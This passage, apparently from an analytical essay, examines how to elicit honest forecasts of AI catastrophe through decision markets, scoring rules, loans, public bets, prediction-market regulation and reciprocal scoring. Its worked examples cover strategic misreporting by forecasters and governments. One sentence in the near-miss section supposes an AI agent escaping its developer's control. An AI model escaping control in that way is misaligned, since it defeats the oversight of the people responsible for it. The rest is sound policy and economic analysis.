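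In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that always choosing the option that looks best in the markets gives traders a reason to misreport. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a government 400 units and a safety programme costs 30, so the programme is worth running if it lowers the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. The markets put the risk at 20% without the programme and 5% with it. An analyst believes the true figures are 15% and 5%. If she reports them, the programme goes ahead, and her correction earns nothing because the forecast for not running it is never tested. If she instead reports 15% both with and without the programme, the government cancels it. She then expects to earn 1 unit for her correction and loses nothing on her false claim, which is never tested. The government saves 30 units but adds 40 units to its expected loss from a catastrophe.

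A single forecaster who pays the full quadratic charge can have the opposite temptation. Suppose it believes the programme would lower the risk only from 20% to 15%, which isn't worth 30 units. If it reports this honestly, the government skips the programme and the forecaster expects to pay 64 units. If it instead states 30% for the risk without the programme, the government runs the programme and the forecaster expects to pay 51 units.

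Changing the scoring rule can't solve the problem for every belief. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare two forecasters who disagree only about one option, which the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given report has the same expected payment for both forecasters, so the same report is best for both. Because their beliefs differ, that report can't be honest for both.

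The damage may be smaller in practice than the theorem allows. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated software agents that learned to forecast for reward. When the decision maker always took the best-looking option, manipulation emerged, but the decisions were often surprisingly good.

Honest forecasts can also mislead if the decision depends on information that arrives later. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that governments tend to impose mask mandates when a pandemic is bad, so forecasters should expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even if masks save lives. Suppose, similarly, that a government will run an AI safety programme only if test results are alarming. After alarming results, the risk would be 30% without the programme and 10% with it. After reassuring results, it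 would be 4% without and 2% with. Honest forecasts made before the tests are then 10% with the programme and 4% without it, so the programme appears to more than double the risk. Hanson's remedies, which *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* repeats, include letting people with inside information trade and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it.

### Sometimes leaving out the programme at random

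Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore honesty by having the decision maker choose at random, with every option possible. The decision maker then divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the programme has a 99% chance of running, the score for the forecast without it counts 100 times over when the programme does not run. For the party that believes 20% and 5%, the expected charge is

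0.99 × (1/0.99) × 19 + 0.01 × 100 × 64 = 19 + 64 = 83.

The probabilities cancel, so the party can't lower its expected charge by influencing the decision, and it does best by reporting both forecasts honestly. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked everything. Random choice also removes the problem with mask mandates, because bad news doesn't affect a lottery's outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every option is possible.

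The charges, however, become extremely uneven:

| What happens | Chance, by the party's beliefs | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Programme runs, no catastrophe | 94.05% | 1 |
| Programme runs, catastrophe | 4.95% | 365 |
| No programme, no catastrophe | 0.8% | 1,600 |
| No programme, catastrophe | 0.2% | 25,600 |

The largest charge is 64 times what the party would lose in the catastrophe, and the charges average 83 units with a standard deviation of about 1,150. This variation may lead a risk-averse party to shade its forecasts. A smaller b would reduce the charges, but it would also reduce the penalty for lying. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero, so limited funds set a minimum probability for each option in the lottery. If the government could collect at most 2,560 units from the party, it would have to leave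 out the programme at least 10% of the time to collect the full charge on a forecast of 20%.

A lottery with a 1% chance of cancelling the programme raises the expected risk by 0.15 percentage points, which might be acceptable in exchange for honest forecasts. But if the draw does cancel the programme, a government that believes it could cut the risk from 20% to 5% must decline to do so and explain this to its citizens. Chen and colleagues concede that even a manager choosing between two software developers would not credibly risk hiring the slower one. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they would act. If forecasters expect the government to overrule the lottery, they will treat the programme as certain to run and again have no reason to be honest about the risk without it.

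*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, because randomly failing to act usually does much less harm than randomly acting. That is reasonable when the status quo is tolerable, but here failing to act is the dangerous option. Randomly deciding whether to carry out one part of the programme, such as a second round of testing, would be easier to accept, though it would only test forecasts about that part.

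### Doing without the lottery

A government that only wants good advice can pay one adviser according to the result. Suppose the adviser bears a tenth of the government's costs, losing 40 units if there is a catastrophe and 3 if the programme runs. An adviser who believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the programme and 5% with it expects to lose 8 units without it and 5 with it, and so recommends it. Chen and colleagues show that the government can always follow such advice without distorting the adviser's incentive. But a recommendation doesn't reveal what the adviser believes the risk would be without the programme, so it can't determine contributions.

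Hudson's own solution is to make forecasters compete by giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the government towards a more predictable option, because everyone's score rises equally. With two or more forecasters, the government can always take the option it prefers. But Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, while A, B and C disagree. The basic version also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about options the government doesn't take.

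Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was from the score, so forecasters gain nothing by steering towards cases that are easy to predict. For a yes-or-no event, their estimate needs at least two outcomes under each option that occurs, so it can't be used for a single catastrophe.

### Forecasting a proxy

Another way to avoid the lottery is to score forecasts of something other than the catastrophe. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company choosing between two product lines. The company has its own imperfect evidence about which will succeed. It asks experts to forecast that evidence rather than the products' success, scores them against it, and then picks the line that looks best given everything it has learned. The scores don't depend on the choice, so the company never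 has to pick the line it thinks is worse. In simulations, software agents trained this way performed about as well as a statistical model with access to all their information.

The proxy must be verifiable, correlated with how good the options are, and unaffected by the decision. Whoever holds the evidence must report it truthfully and not collude with the forecasters.

Counts of serious incidents are a problematic basis for scoring forecasts of AI risk, because a successful programme would reduce them and closer monitoring might increase the number that companies report. They would work better if the count ended before the programme began. Apart from scoring, they could also serve as triggers in a contract. Evaluation results meet the requirements better. A testing institute could ask each party how likely it is that an existing model will give substantial help with a biological weapon in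 a specified test, run the test before deciding on the programme, and score the forecasts within weeks. The company that built the model should not forecast the result if it has already run the test.

Correlation with catastrophe is harder to establish. Suppose everyone agrees that the model would fail the test with probability 70% if a catastrophe would happen without a programme, and 10% otherwise. A party that believes the risk is p should then forecast a failure with probability 10% + 0.6p. A, B and C would state 19%, 16% and 13%, and the institute could work out that their beliefs are 15%, 10% and 5%. But a party that believes the risk is 10%, and thinks that a model on course for catastrophe would certainly fail, would also state 19%. The institute can't tell this party from A. Proxy forecasting therefore avoids the need to observe whether a catastrophe would have happened, but it relies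 on a relationship between test failure and catastrophe that nobody has measured, since there have been no AI catastrophes.

A simpler approach is to treat the proxy as the true probability. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that the scores then reflect accuracy only if the proxy is unbiased. A raw incident count or test result would be biased. Proxy scoring in general has some experimental support. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports a study by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring and the quadratic rule improved forecasts of low-probability events by about the same amount, compared with asking people without an incentive.

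### Forecasters with a stake

Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters care only about their scores, and Wang and Pfeiffer's argument for proxies needs the same assumption. Lovén and colleagues point out that the random-choice repair can't be used when a forecaster has its own stake in the decision. Suppose a company would lose 10 units if the programme ran, and the government runs it with probability 99% if the forecasts show that it reduces the risk by more than 7.5 points, and 1% otherwise. By stating 12% instead of 20% for the risk without the programme, the company loses 2.6 units of expected score but reduces its expected loss from the programme by 9.8 units.

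A proxy can make this bias worse. When the event itself is scored with b = 5,000, a contribution of one unit per percentage point biases the forecast by one point. With the test described above, a one-point lie about the risk shifts the forecast of the test result by only 0.6 points. The penalty for that lie is therefore 36% of what it was, and the bias grows to about 2.8 points, more than half the probability C believes.

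## Public bets on catastrophe and payment in advance

A scoring rule works only if someone can make the payments it sets once the outcome is known. After a catastrophe, the sponsor may no longer exist, banks and courts may have stopped working, and the reporter may have no use for money. People who disagree about AI risk have avoided this problem by having the person who doubts the catastrophe pay first. The person who expects it pays back a larger sum if the world survives. A sponsor can turn a proper scoring rule into a loan in the same way. However, the terms a party will accept depend on its cost of borrowing as well as its belief, and when the risk is small, the cost of borrowing can matter more.

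### When only survivors can pay

Suppose A, who believes the risk is 15%, makes an ordinary bet with C, who believes it is 5%. A will pay C 10 units if the world survives, and C will pay A 90 units if it does not. If money kept its value after a catastrophe, each would expect to gain 5 units. If money became worthless, A could only lose, however much C promised to pay.

Scoring rules fail for the same reason. Under the quadratic rule, a party that states r pays br² if the world survives, which is now the only payment it cares about. Its expected cost is (1 − p)br², which is lowest at r = 0 regardless of its belief p, so A, B and C would all state zero. Under a different rule, another report might pay best if the world survives, but all three would still choose the same one, whatever they believed.

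Many catastrophes would leave survivors with some use for money. If a unit paid after the catastrophe is worth a fraction v of a unit paid otherwise, the best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

r/(1 − r) = v × p/(1 − p).

With v at 10%, A states 1.7%, B 1.1% and C 0.5%. A designer who knew v could calculate the parties' beliefs from these figures, but the parties may well disagree about how much of the financial system would survive. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* discusses Robin Hanson's suggestion to trade tickets to refuges, which would hold their value in a disaster. The price of a ticket should rise with the risk, but only if refuges protect against the disaster and guards honour the tickets when it comes.

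### A scoring rule in the form of a loan

The alternative is to make every payment either before the outcome or in a world that survives. A party that states r receives b(2r − r²) now and owes 2br if the world survives to an agreed date. Since it believes survival has probability 1 − p, its expected gain is

b(2r − r²) − (1 − p) × 2br = 2bpr − br².

This changes with r at the rate 2b(p − r), so the party gains most by stating p. The table shows the honest reports when b = 100, ignoring interest for now.

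| Party | Stated risk | Receives now | Owes if the world survives | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 27.75 | 30 | 2.25 |
| B | 10% | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 5% | 9.75 | 10 | 0.25 |

The loan is the quadratic rule with different payment times. A party that receives b(2r − r²) now and repays 2br on survival loses br² overall, the same as under the original rule. If the catastrophe happens, the party keeps what it received, which equals b minus the usual charge of b(1 − r)². The fixed bonus of b does not affect which report is best. Any proper scoring rule can be rearranged this way if the sponsor pays each party now what the rule would have paid after a catastrophe, and each party, on survival, pays back the difference between that amount and what the rule gives on survival.

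A lender could also offer the party a series of small loans on worsening terms: 99 units now for 100 on survival, then 98, then 97, until the terms no longer suit the party. A expects to repay 85 of every 100 units, so it accepts offers down to 85. C stops at 95.

A party can always state zero and owe nothing, so no party loses by taking part. The loan therefore satisfies the participation constraint without the compensation that a quadratic charge would need. However, the sponsor has to provide the money in advance. It gains br² on each loan if the world survives and loses everything it lent if the world does not, though in that case the loss no longer matters to it.

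As with the scores in the previous section, the loan tests the risk that remains after any safety effort. Paying in advance also does nothing about a party's stake in the decision. If stating r also costs a contribution of k·r, the expected gain becomes 2bpr − br² − kr, and the best report is again

r = p − k/(2b).

With k = 100 and b = 100, the bias is 50 percentage points, so A, B and C all state zero. Reducing the bias to one point again requires b = 5,000. The sponsor then has to lend the three parties a total of about 2,550 units, which is about 70 times the 36 units that the efficient safety effort costs.

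### The cost of borrowing

Repayment may be ten years away, and a party that can earn interest on the money meanwhile will value a future unit at less than a present one. Let m be what a party thinks a unit repaid on survival is worth, compared with a unit received now. Its expected gain is b(2r − r²) − m(1 − p) × 2br, so its best report is

r = 1 − m(1 − p).

This equals p only if m is 1. The designer can try to ensure that by adding interest to the debt, but would need to know each party's borrowing rate. Other things also change m. A party that sees a 10% chance of defaulting and escaping the debt has an m of 0.9. A party that would find money more useful after the danger had passed has an m above 1.

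| Circumstances | m | A states | B states | C states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest fully corrected, no default | 1 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Ten years at 5%, no interest added | 0.61 | 48% | 45% | 42% |
| 5% added, but the party borrows at 6% | 0.91 | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| 10% chance of default | 0.9 | 24% | 19% | 15% |
| Money 10% more useful after survival | 1.1 | 7% | 1% | 0% |

For small risks, an error of one percentage point in m shifts the report by almost one point. If C borrowed at about 6.2% and A at 5%, but the designer charged both 5%, they would state the same probability. Increasing b reduces the bias from a contribution but not the bias from an error in m, because it scales up the profit from cheap borrowing along with the penalty for misreporting.

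### Bets people have made

The best-known bet of this kind was made in 2017 by Bryan Caplan, an economist who considers extinction by AI a fanciful worry, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of it. Under the terms set out in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 and will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. If either man dies first, the claim passes to Caplan's heirs or the debt to Yudkowsky's, though Yudkowsky's heirs owe it only if they inherit more than $200 from him. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, because Yudkowsky was betting on AI that nobody controls.

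In 2024 Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction within years, made a larger bet with a donor, Vasco Grilo. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn will pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He then made a similar bet with Bruce, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who donated $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people are alive on each date.

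Colbourn accepted Caplan's terms too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250, for which Colbourn will owe an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan considers this a much better deal than the 2017 bet because he will double his money in under four years instead of almost thirteen.

A bet on fixed terms reveals less than a scoring rule, because it shows only which side of a threshold each person is on. Someone who receives $100 for a possible debt of $200 breaks even, with no interest, if survival has a probability of 50%. The bet suits anyone who puts the risk above 50%, whether at 51% or 99%. If the borrower can earn real interest at a rate i for T years, the break-even risk is

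1 − (1 + i)^T/2.

Over the thirteen years of the 2017 bet, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 50% if the real interest rate is zero, 35% at 2% a year, 17% at 4% and about 6% at 5%. It reaches zero at roughly 5.5%, because $100 would grow to $200 in that time without a bet. Caplan made the same calculation and described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's catastrophe.

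The same two-for-one terms imply a much higher probability over a shorter period:

| Bet | Paid in advance | Due on survival | Deadline | Break-even risk, no interest | Break-even risk, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 50% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 50% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | 50% | about 40% |

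With interest at 5%, a person who believed the risk by 2030 was 10% could have taken Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet and expected a small profit, so the bet doesn't show that he put the risk above 50%. Colbourn's bets are better evidence of a high estimate, if he could have borrowed elsewhere at ordinary rates and cared only about the money.

### A bet that both sides can survive

Bettors can avoid advance payment by choosing an event that leaves the loser able to pay. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an agreement made on the social network X on 15 and 16 August. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 that AI would cause explosive economic growth in the United States. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person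 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes a rebound from a recession, and a further clause excludes AI systems from the population figure.

The stakes of one to four imply a break-even probability of 20%. Interest hardly affects this figure, because nobody pays until the bet is settled and all sums rise with inflation. The value of money to the winners affects it more. If growth that fast made everyone rich, an extra dollar might be worth half as much to them as in an ordinary economy, which would raise their break-even probability to 33%.

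The bet is useful evidence about how fast its parties expect AI to transform the economy, but only indirect evidence about catastrophe. The economy could grow 15% in a year while people keep control of AI, and an AI-assisted biological attack could happen in a year of ordinary growth. Someone who expects an early catastrophe might even bet against rapid growth, because they think disaster would come before the growth showed up in the statistics.

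### Whether the pessimist can spend the money

The most common objection to payment in advance is that the pessimist has to keep enough money to repay the debt, and so never gets to use the payment. At 5% interest, a pessimist who will owe $200 in thirteen years has to set aside about $106 today. If Caplan paid them $100, they would have about $6 less to spend before the predicted end of the world than if they had refused the bet.

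The loan form of the scoring rule has the same weakness if the sponsor makes each party deposit its full possible repayment of 2br at the start. The party receives b(2r − r²) and hands over 2br, which leaves it br² short. If the world survives, the deposit pays the debt. The party loses br² in every case, so it again states zero, whatever it believes. Payment in advance reveals beliefs only if the party can use the money before the outcome, so the sponsor cannot require a full cash deposit.

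The borrower could repay out of later income. Yudkowsky can find $200 in 2030 without saving for it now, and a deadline some months after the settlement date would help with larger sums. A house could also serve as security, since the owner can keep living in it. But a lender must be confident that a court would enforce the agreement. Bruce, who published a legal template for these arrangements, described enforceability as a bottleneck. The parties to the growth bet required no deposit and rely on their reputations.

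Lenders can accept some risk of default if the terms are generous. At 5% interest, a lender who is certain that humanity will survive still expects to profit on the terms of the €10,000 bet if the chance of repayment is above 60%. Default is a bigger problem on the borrower's side, because a party that intends to default has an m of zero and does best by stating a risk of 100%, which brings it the maximum payment of b. Debts between states are harder to enforce than debts between friends, so a government's high estimate may only mean that it does not expect to repay.

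Access to ordinary loans also affects what a refusal shows. If a pessimist can borrow from a bank on better terms than the optimist offers, they gain nothing from the bet, so refusing it shows nothing about their belief. At 6% a year above inflation, a borrower of $100 in 2017 would owe about $213 in 2030, so Yudkowsky's terms were similar to those of a fairly expensive loan. In his post about the second bet, Caplan writes that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously.

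That inference is too quick because it assumes that a pessimist wants to spend much more before the end and can borrow the money to do so. Extra money matters less as spending rises, most people care what would happen to their family and reputation if they turned out to be wrong, and banks limit loans according to income. Even someone who puts the risk at 30% expects a 70% chance of having to live with the debt. In the formula, if a unit repaid on survival matters 10% more to B than a unit received now, B states 1% despite believing 10%. A lack of heavy borrowing is some evidence that a person isn't nearly certain of an early end, but it is weak evidence about whether they believe in a risk of 5% or 15%.

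A pessimist can also want the money for something other than personal enjoyment. Colbourn's went to PauseAI, and he thought that money spent on its campaign in 2024 could do far more good than the same sum at the end of 2027. That lowers m and makes the bet attractive at a lower estimate of the risk. He also wanted the publicity, because a public wager would show that he took the danger seriously. Bruce reports that Colbourn preferred partners who would not otherwise have given to such causes. If the publicity from the €10,000 bet was worth €2,000 to him, his break-even risk fell from 50% to 40% before interest. The 2017 agreement also had a purpose besides money, since its terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world from ending.

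### Near misses and policy outcomes

Repeated bets usually take money from people whose estimates are wrong, but bets on catastrophes cannot do this evenly. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that someone who greatly overestimates the risk can expect to lose money gradually, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the catastrophe happens. Suppose the sponsor repeats the loan every ten years with b = 100. In each decade that the world survives, A loses 2.25 units and C loses 0.25. Even if the risk really is 15% each decade, C will have done better whenever people survive to compare the results. A still does best by its own beliefs if it reports honestly, but a government that judges its analysts by their winnings would promote the ones who state low risks.

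The post therefore proposes markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or the rate of accidents in nuclear plants and biology laboratories. These events are survivable and happen often enough that both optimists and pessimists lose money when they are wrong. The equivalent for AI might be an agent that escapes its developer's control and is caught before it does serious harm. As with the proxies in the previous section, the main weakness of such a market would be that its relationship to catastrophe is unknown.

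Pessimists could instead bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on large data centres or an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. They would then collect their winnings in the worlds where they most expect to be alive. Suppose a trader thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with it and 30% without it. She values money only if the world survives. A contract that pays 1 unit if the moratorium passes is worth 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 to her. A unit of cash is worth the overall chance of survival, 0.19 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.75. She is therefore willing to pay up to 0.19/0.75, or about 0.25 units, for a contract on an event she considers 20% likely.

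The extra 5 cents reflects her belief that the moratorium would reduce the risk, but other people see only the price. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and the moratorium is 25% likely would pay the same. As more traders buy for her reason, the price becomes less informative about the moratorium's chances. She also has to assume that money would still be useful in a world with good policy. Holders of the contract also gain a reason to lobby for or against the moratorium, depending on which side they bought.

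### Legal limits on catastrophe markets

Public markets could collect many such bets and publish the price, but operators and regulators have been unwilling to let people trade on mass death. On 3 March 2026 the prediction market Polymarket offered a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated by the end of March, June or the year. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that the contract was up for a few hours and drew close to a million dollars in trades. Polymarket then archived the page, which removed the public record, although many old and settled markets remain on the site. According to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), the company also deleted a post on X that gave a 22% chance of a detonation during the year.

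The critics The Block describes worried more about who would win than about whether winners could collect. Days earlier, several new accounts had made roughly a million dollars by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before the strikes happened. A month later, Polymarket withdrew another war market and said it should not have posted it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

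Kalshi, a rival exchange, tried to deal with the problem in the contract. Its market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power had a clause for his death, under which the exchange settled positions at the last traded price. A catastrophe market with such a clause would reward traders for predicting how alarmed other traders would be just before the event, so its price could no longer be read as the probability of the event.

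In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, approved a new rule on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It will take effect 60 days after official publication. The rule covers contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and activity that breaks federal or state law (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The CFTC can open a review within ten days of a contract's listing and has 90 days to prohibit the contract. If it issues no order in that time, trading may continue. The rule bans no category outright, but the CFTC expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination are contrary to the public interest. A 2024 proposal would have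 prohibited all five categories automatically. The CFTC withdrew it in February (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026).

AI catastrophe is not on the list, so whether the new rule covers a contract on it would depend largely on the wording. The rule applies when an event within a listed activity determines the settlement. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal the CFTC published in June, explains how the agency would treat broadly worded contracts. A contract on whether a named president leaves office would involve assassination, since that is one way he might leave, unless the terms excluded it. On that reading, a contract on whether AI causes a million deaths would involve terrorism and war, because an AI-designed pathogen or an AI-directed attack could settle it. The exchange could exclude those causes, but the price would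 then cover only accidents and AI systems acting on their own, which is a different and smaller risk.

Contracts on policy and the economy are more likely to be allowed. Under the June proposal, for example, a contract on new airport screening procedures would not involve terrorism, because an administrative act decides the outcome. A contract on an AI moratorium or on economic growth should fall outside the list for the same reason. For contracts that are on the list, the CFTC also considers arguments in favour, including what businesses could learn from their prices and the likelihood that a ban would push trading to less regulated markets abroad. It weighs these against the risk that people will exploit confidential information. That risk is fairly serious for AI, where employees of a few companies see test results that nobody else has.

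### When the policy matters more than the wager

None of these rules would stop governments from writing bets into their own agreement. Size is a harder problem, because a bet that is large by private standards is tiny compared with what a government stands to gain or lose from AI policy.

In the loan form, an honest report can earn at most bp² more than a report of zero. With b = 100, this is 2.25 units for A and 0.25 for C. Suppose A has a large AI industry and that, unless it reports zero risk, other states will demand limits that it expects to lose 1,000 units from. To make honesty worth that loss, b would have to be about 44,000. The sponsor would then lend A more than 12,000 units, over thirty times what A would lose in the catastrophe. If a report of 5% also avoided the limits, A would give up less of its gain by lying, so b would have to be even larger.

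A state can also bet heavily on a catastrophe it doesn't believe in. If C's companies trail A's, C might state a probability of 30% to support limits that would fall mostly on A. With b = 100, it would receive 51 units in advance and owe 60 on survival. If C actually believes the probability is 5%, it would expect to end up 6.25 units worse off than if it had been honest. C would still come out ahead if slowing A down is worth 20 units to it, and anyone who took the bet as proof that C's alarm was sincere would be misled.

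Outsiders can still learn something if they can put an upper limit on the state's interest in the policy. As under the quadratic rule, a state that gains at most s from its report will not misstate its belief by more than √(s/b). If s = 1 and b = 100, its belief is within 10 percentage points of what it stated. If s = 1,000, the limit is above 300 points, so the bet rules out nothing. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to Yudkowsky's $100, since a person who has spent a career warning about AI has more at stake in the public's view of the risk than in the wager.

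A refusal to bet is just as hard to interpret. A finance ministry may decline because it can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, because its parliament would object to gambling on mass death, or because the bet would commit it to a number that rivals could quote in negotiations. A government could instead let its analysts bet their own money, since they stand to lose much less from the policy. But the analysts worth listening to would have access to classified tests, and the CFTC warns in its June proposal that contracts touching on national security give such people a reason to leak what they know.

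## Scoring reports against other people's reports

A sponsor who cannot collect payments after a catastrophe can instead score each report against other people's reports. These scores don't depend on the outcome, so the sponsor can pay within days and can ask questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as how much a safety programme reduced the risk. But each respondent's best answer depends on what the others answer. Honesty can therefore be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium under these methods but never a dominant strategy, as Niklas Lehmann points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*.

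The simplest method pays people when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, people label a photograph of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx", because few others will recognise it. Similarly, a company whose unpublished tests point to a 15% risk would do best to report the 5% that everyone else infers from public evidence.

### Predicting another group's median

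Reciprocal scoring tries to overcome this by recruiting forecasters with strong track records. The organiser divides them into two groups and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully, her own best estimate is the best guide to their median.

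When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, careful research is only one of many equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. To rule out the equilibria that take less work, Karger and colleagues assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster will work hard whatever the others do, and that everyone who works hard expects the others who do so to reach the same answer. The second assumption excludes the kind of disagreement that A, B and C have.

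Private information is another difficulty, since a forecaster is rewarded for ignoring evidence that the other group won't see. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A larger team is more likely to find articles in unfamiliar languages, but no more likely to find a company's secret test results.

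When the parties have a stake in the decision, reciprocal scoring works much worse than scoring against outcomes. Suppose A, B and C each lose b times the squared distance between their own report, r, and the average of the other two, and also pay a contribution of k·r. With k = 100 and b = 5,000, each does best to report one percentage point less than the others' average. If all three start at 10%, each wants to report 9%, then 8%, and so on down to zero. Under the quadratic rule, the same b limited the error to one point, because misreporting did not change the outcome against which the parties were scored.

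A larger prize would not reduce the bias. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about being right, and lose α times the squared distance between their report and the truth. If we add the contribution to that model, the average report falls below the average belief by k/(2α), as long as nobody's report reaches zero. This formula does not include the size of the prize, so only the parties' own concern for the truth limits the bias.

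### A trial with 1,284 participants

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, they asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, divided at random into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group entered a random draw for the prizes.

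Scoring against the panel worked about as well as scoring against outcomes. The researchers measured error in standard deviations of the control group's results, where lower is better. Median error was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, outcome scoring had a small but statistically significant advantage.

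Reciprocal scoring normally requires participants to predict one another. Lehmann notes that these participants instead predicted people they had reason to consider better forecasters than themselves, which gave them a stronger incentive to look for the truth. They also had no stake in the forecasts. The trial therefore supports using a trusted panel as a stand-in for the outcome, but it is not evidence that rivals will be honest when scored against each other.

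In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how American policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but they shared an error. In early August, the participants' median forecast for total Covid-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only 15%.

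### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed using such methods for threats to humanity, where feedback on accuracy is slow. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on these threats with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, using reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, such as persuading other participants or forecasting intermediate steps.

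The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A superforecaster who cared only about predicting the experts' median would therefore have done best to answer about 3%, whatever they themselves believed. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for settling on any number that stands out. The background material for the question listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

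The two sides had four months to share arguments and were paid to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. It also reports that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about the risk.

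Later results have not settled who was more credible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. An organiser therefore can't use these results to decide which group's median to reward.

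### The Bayesian Truth Serum

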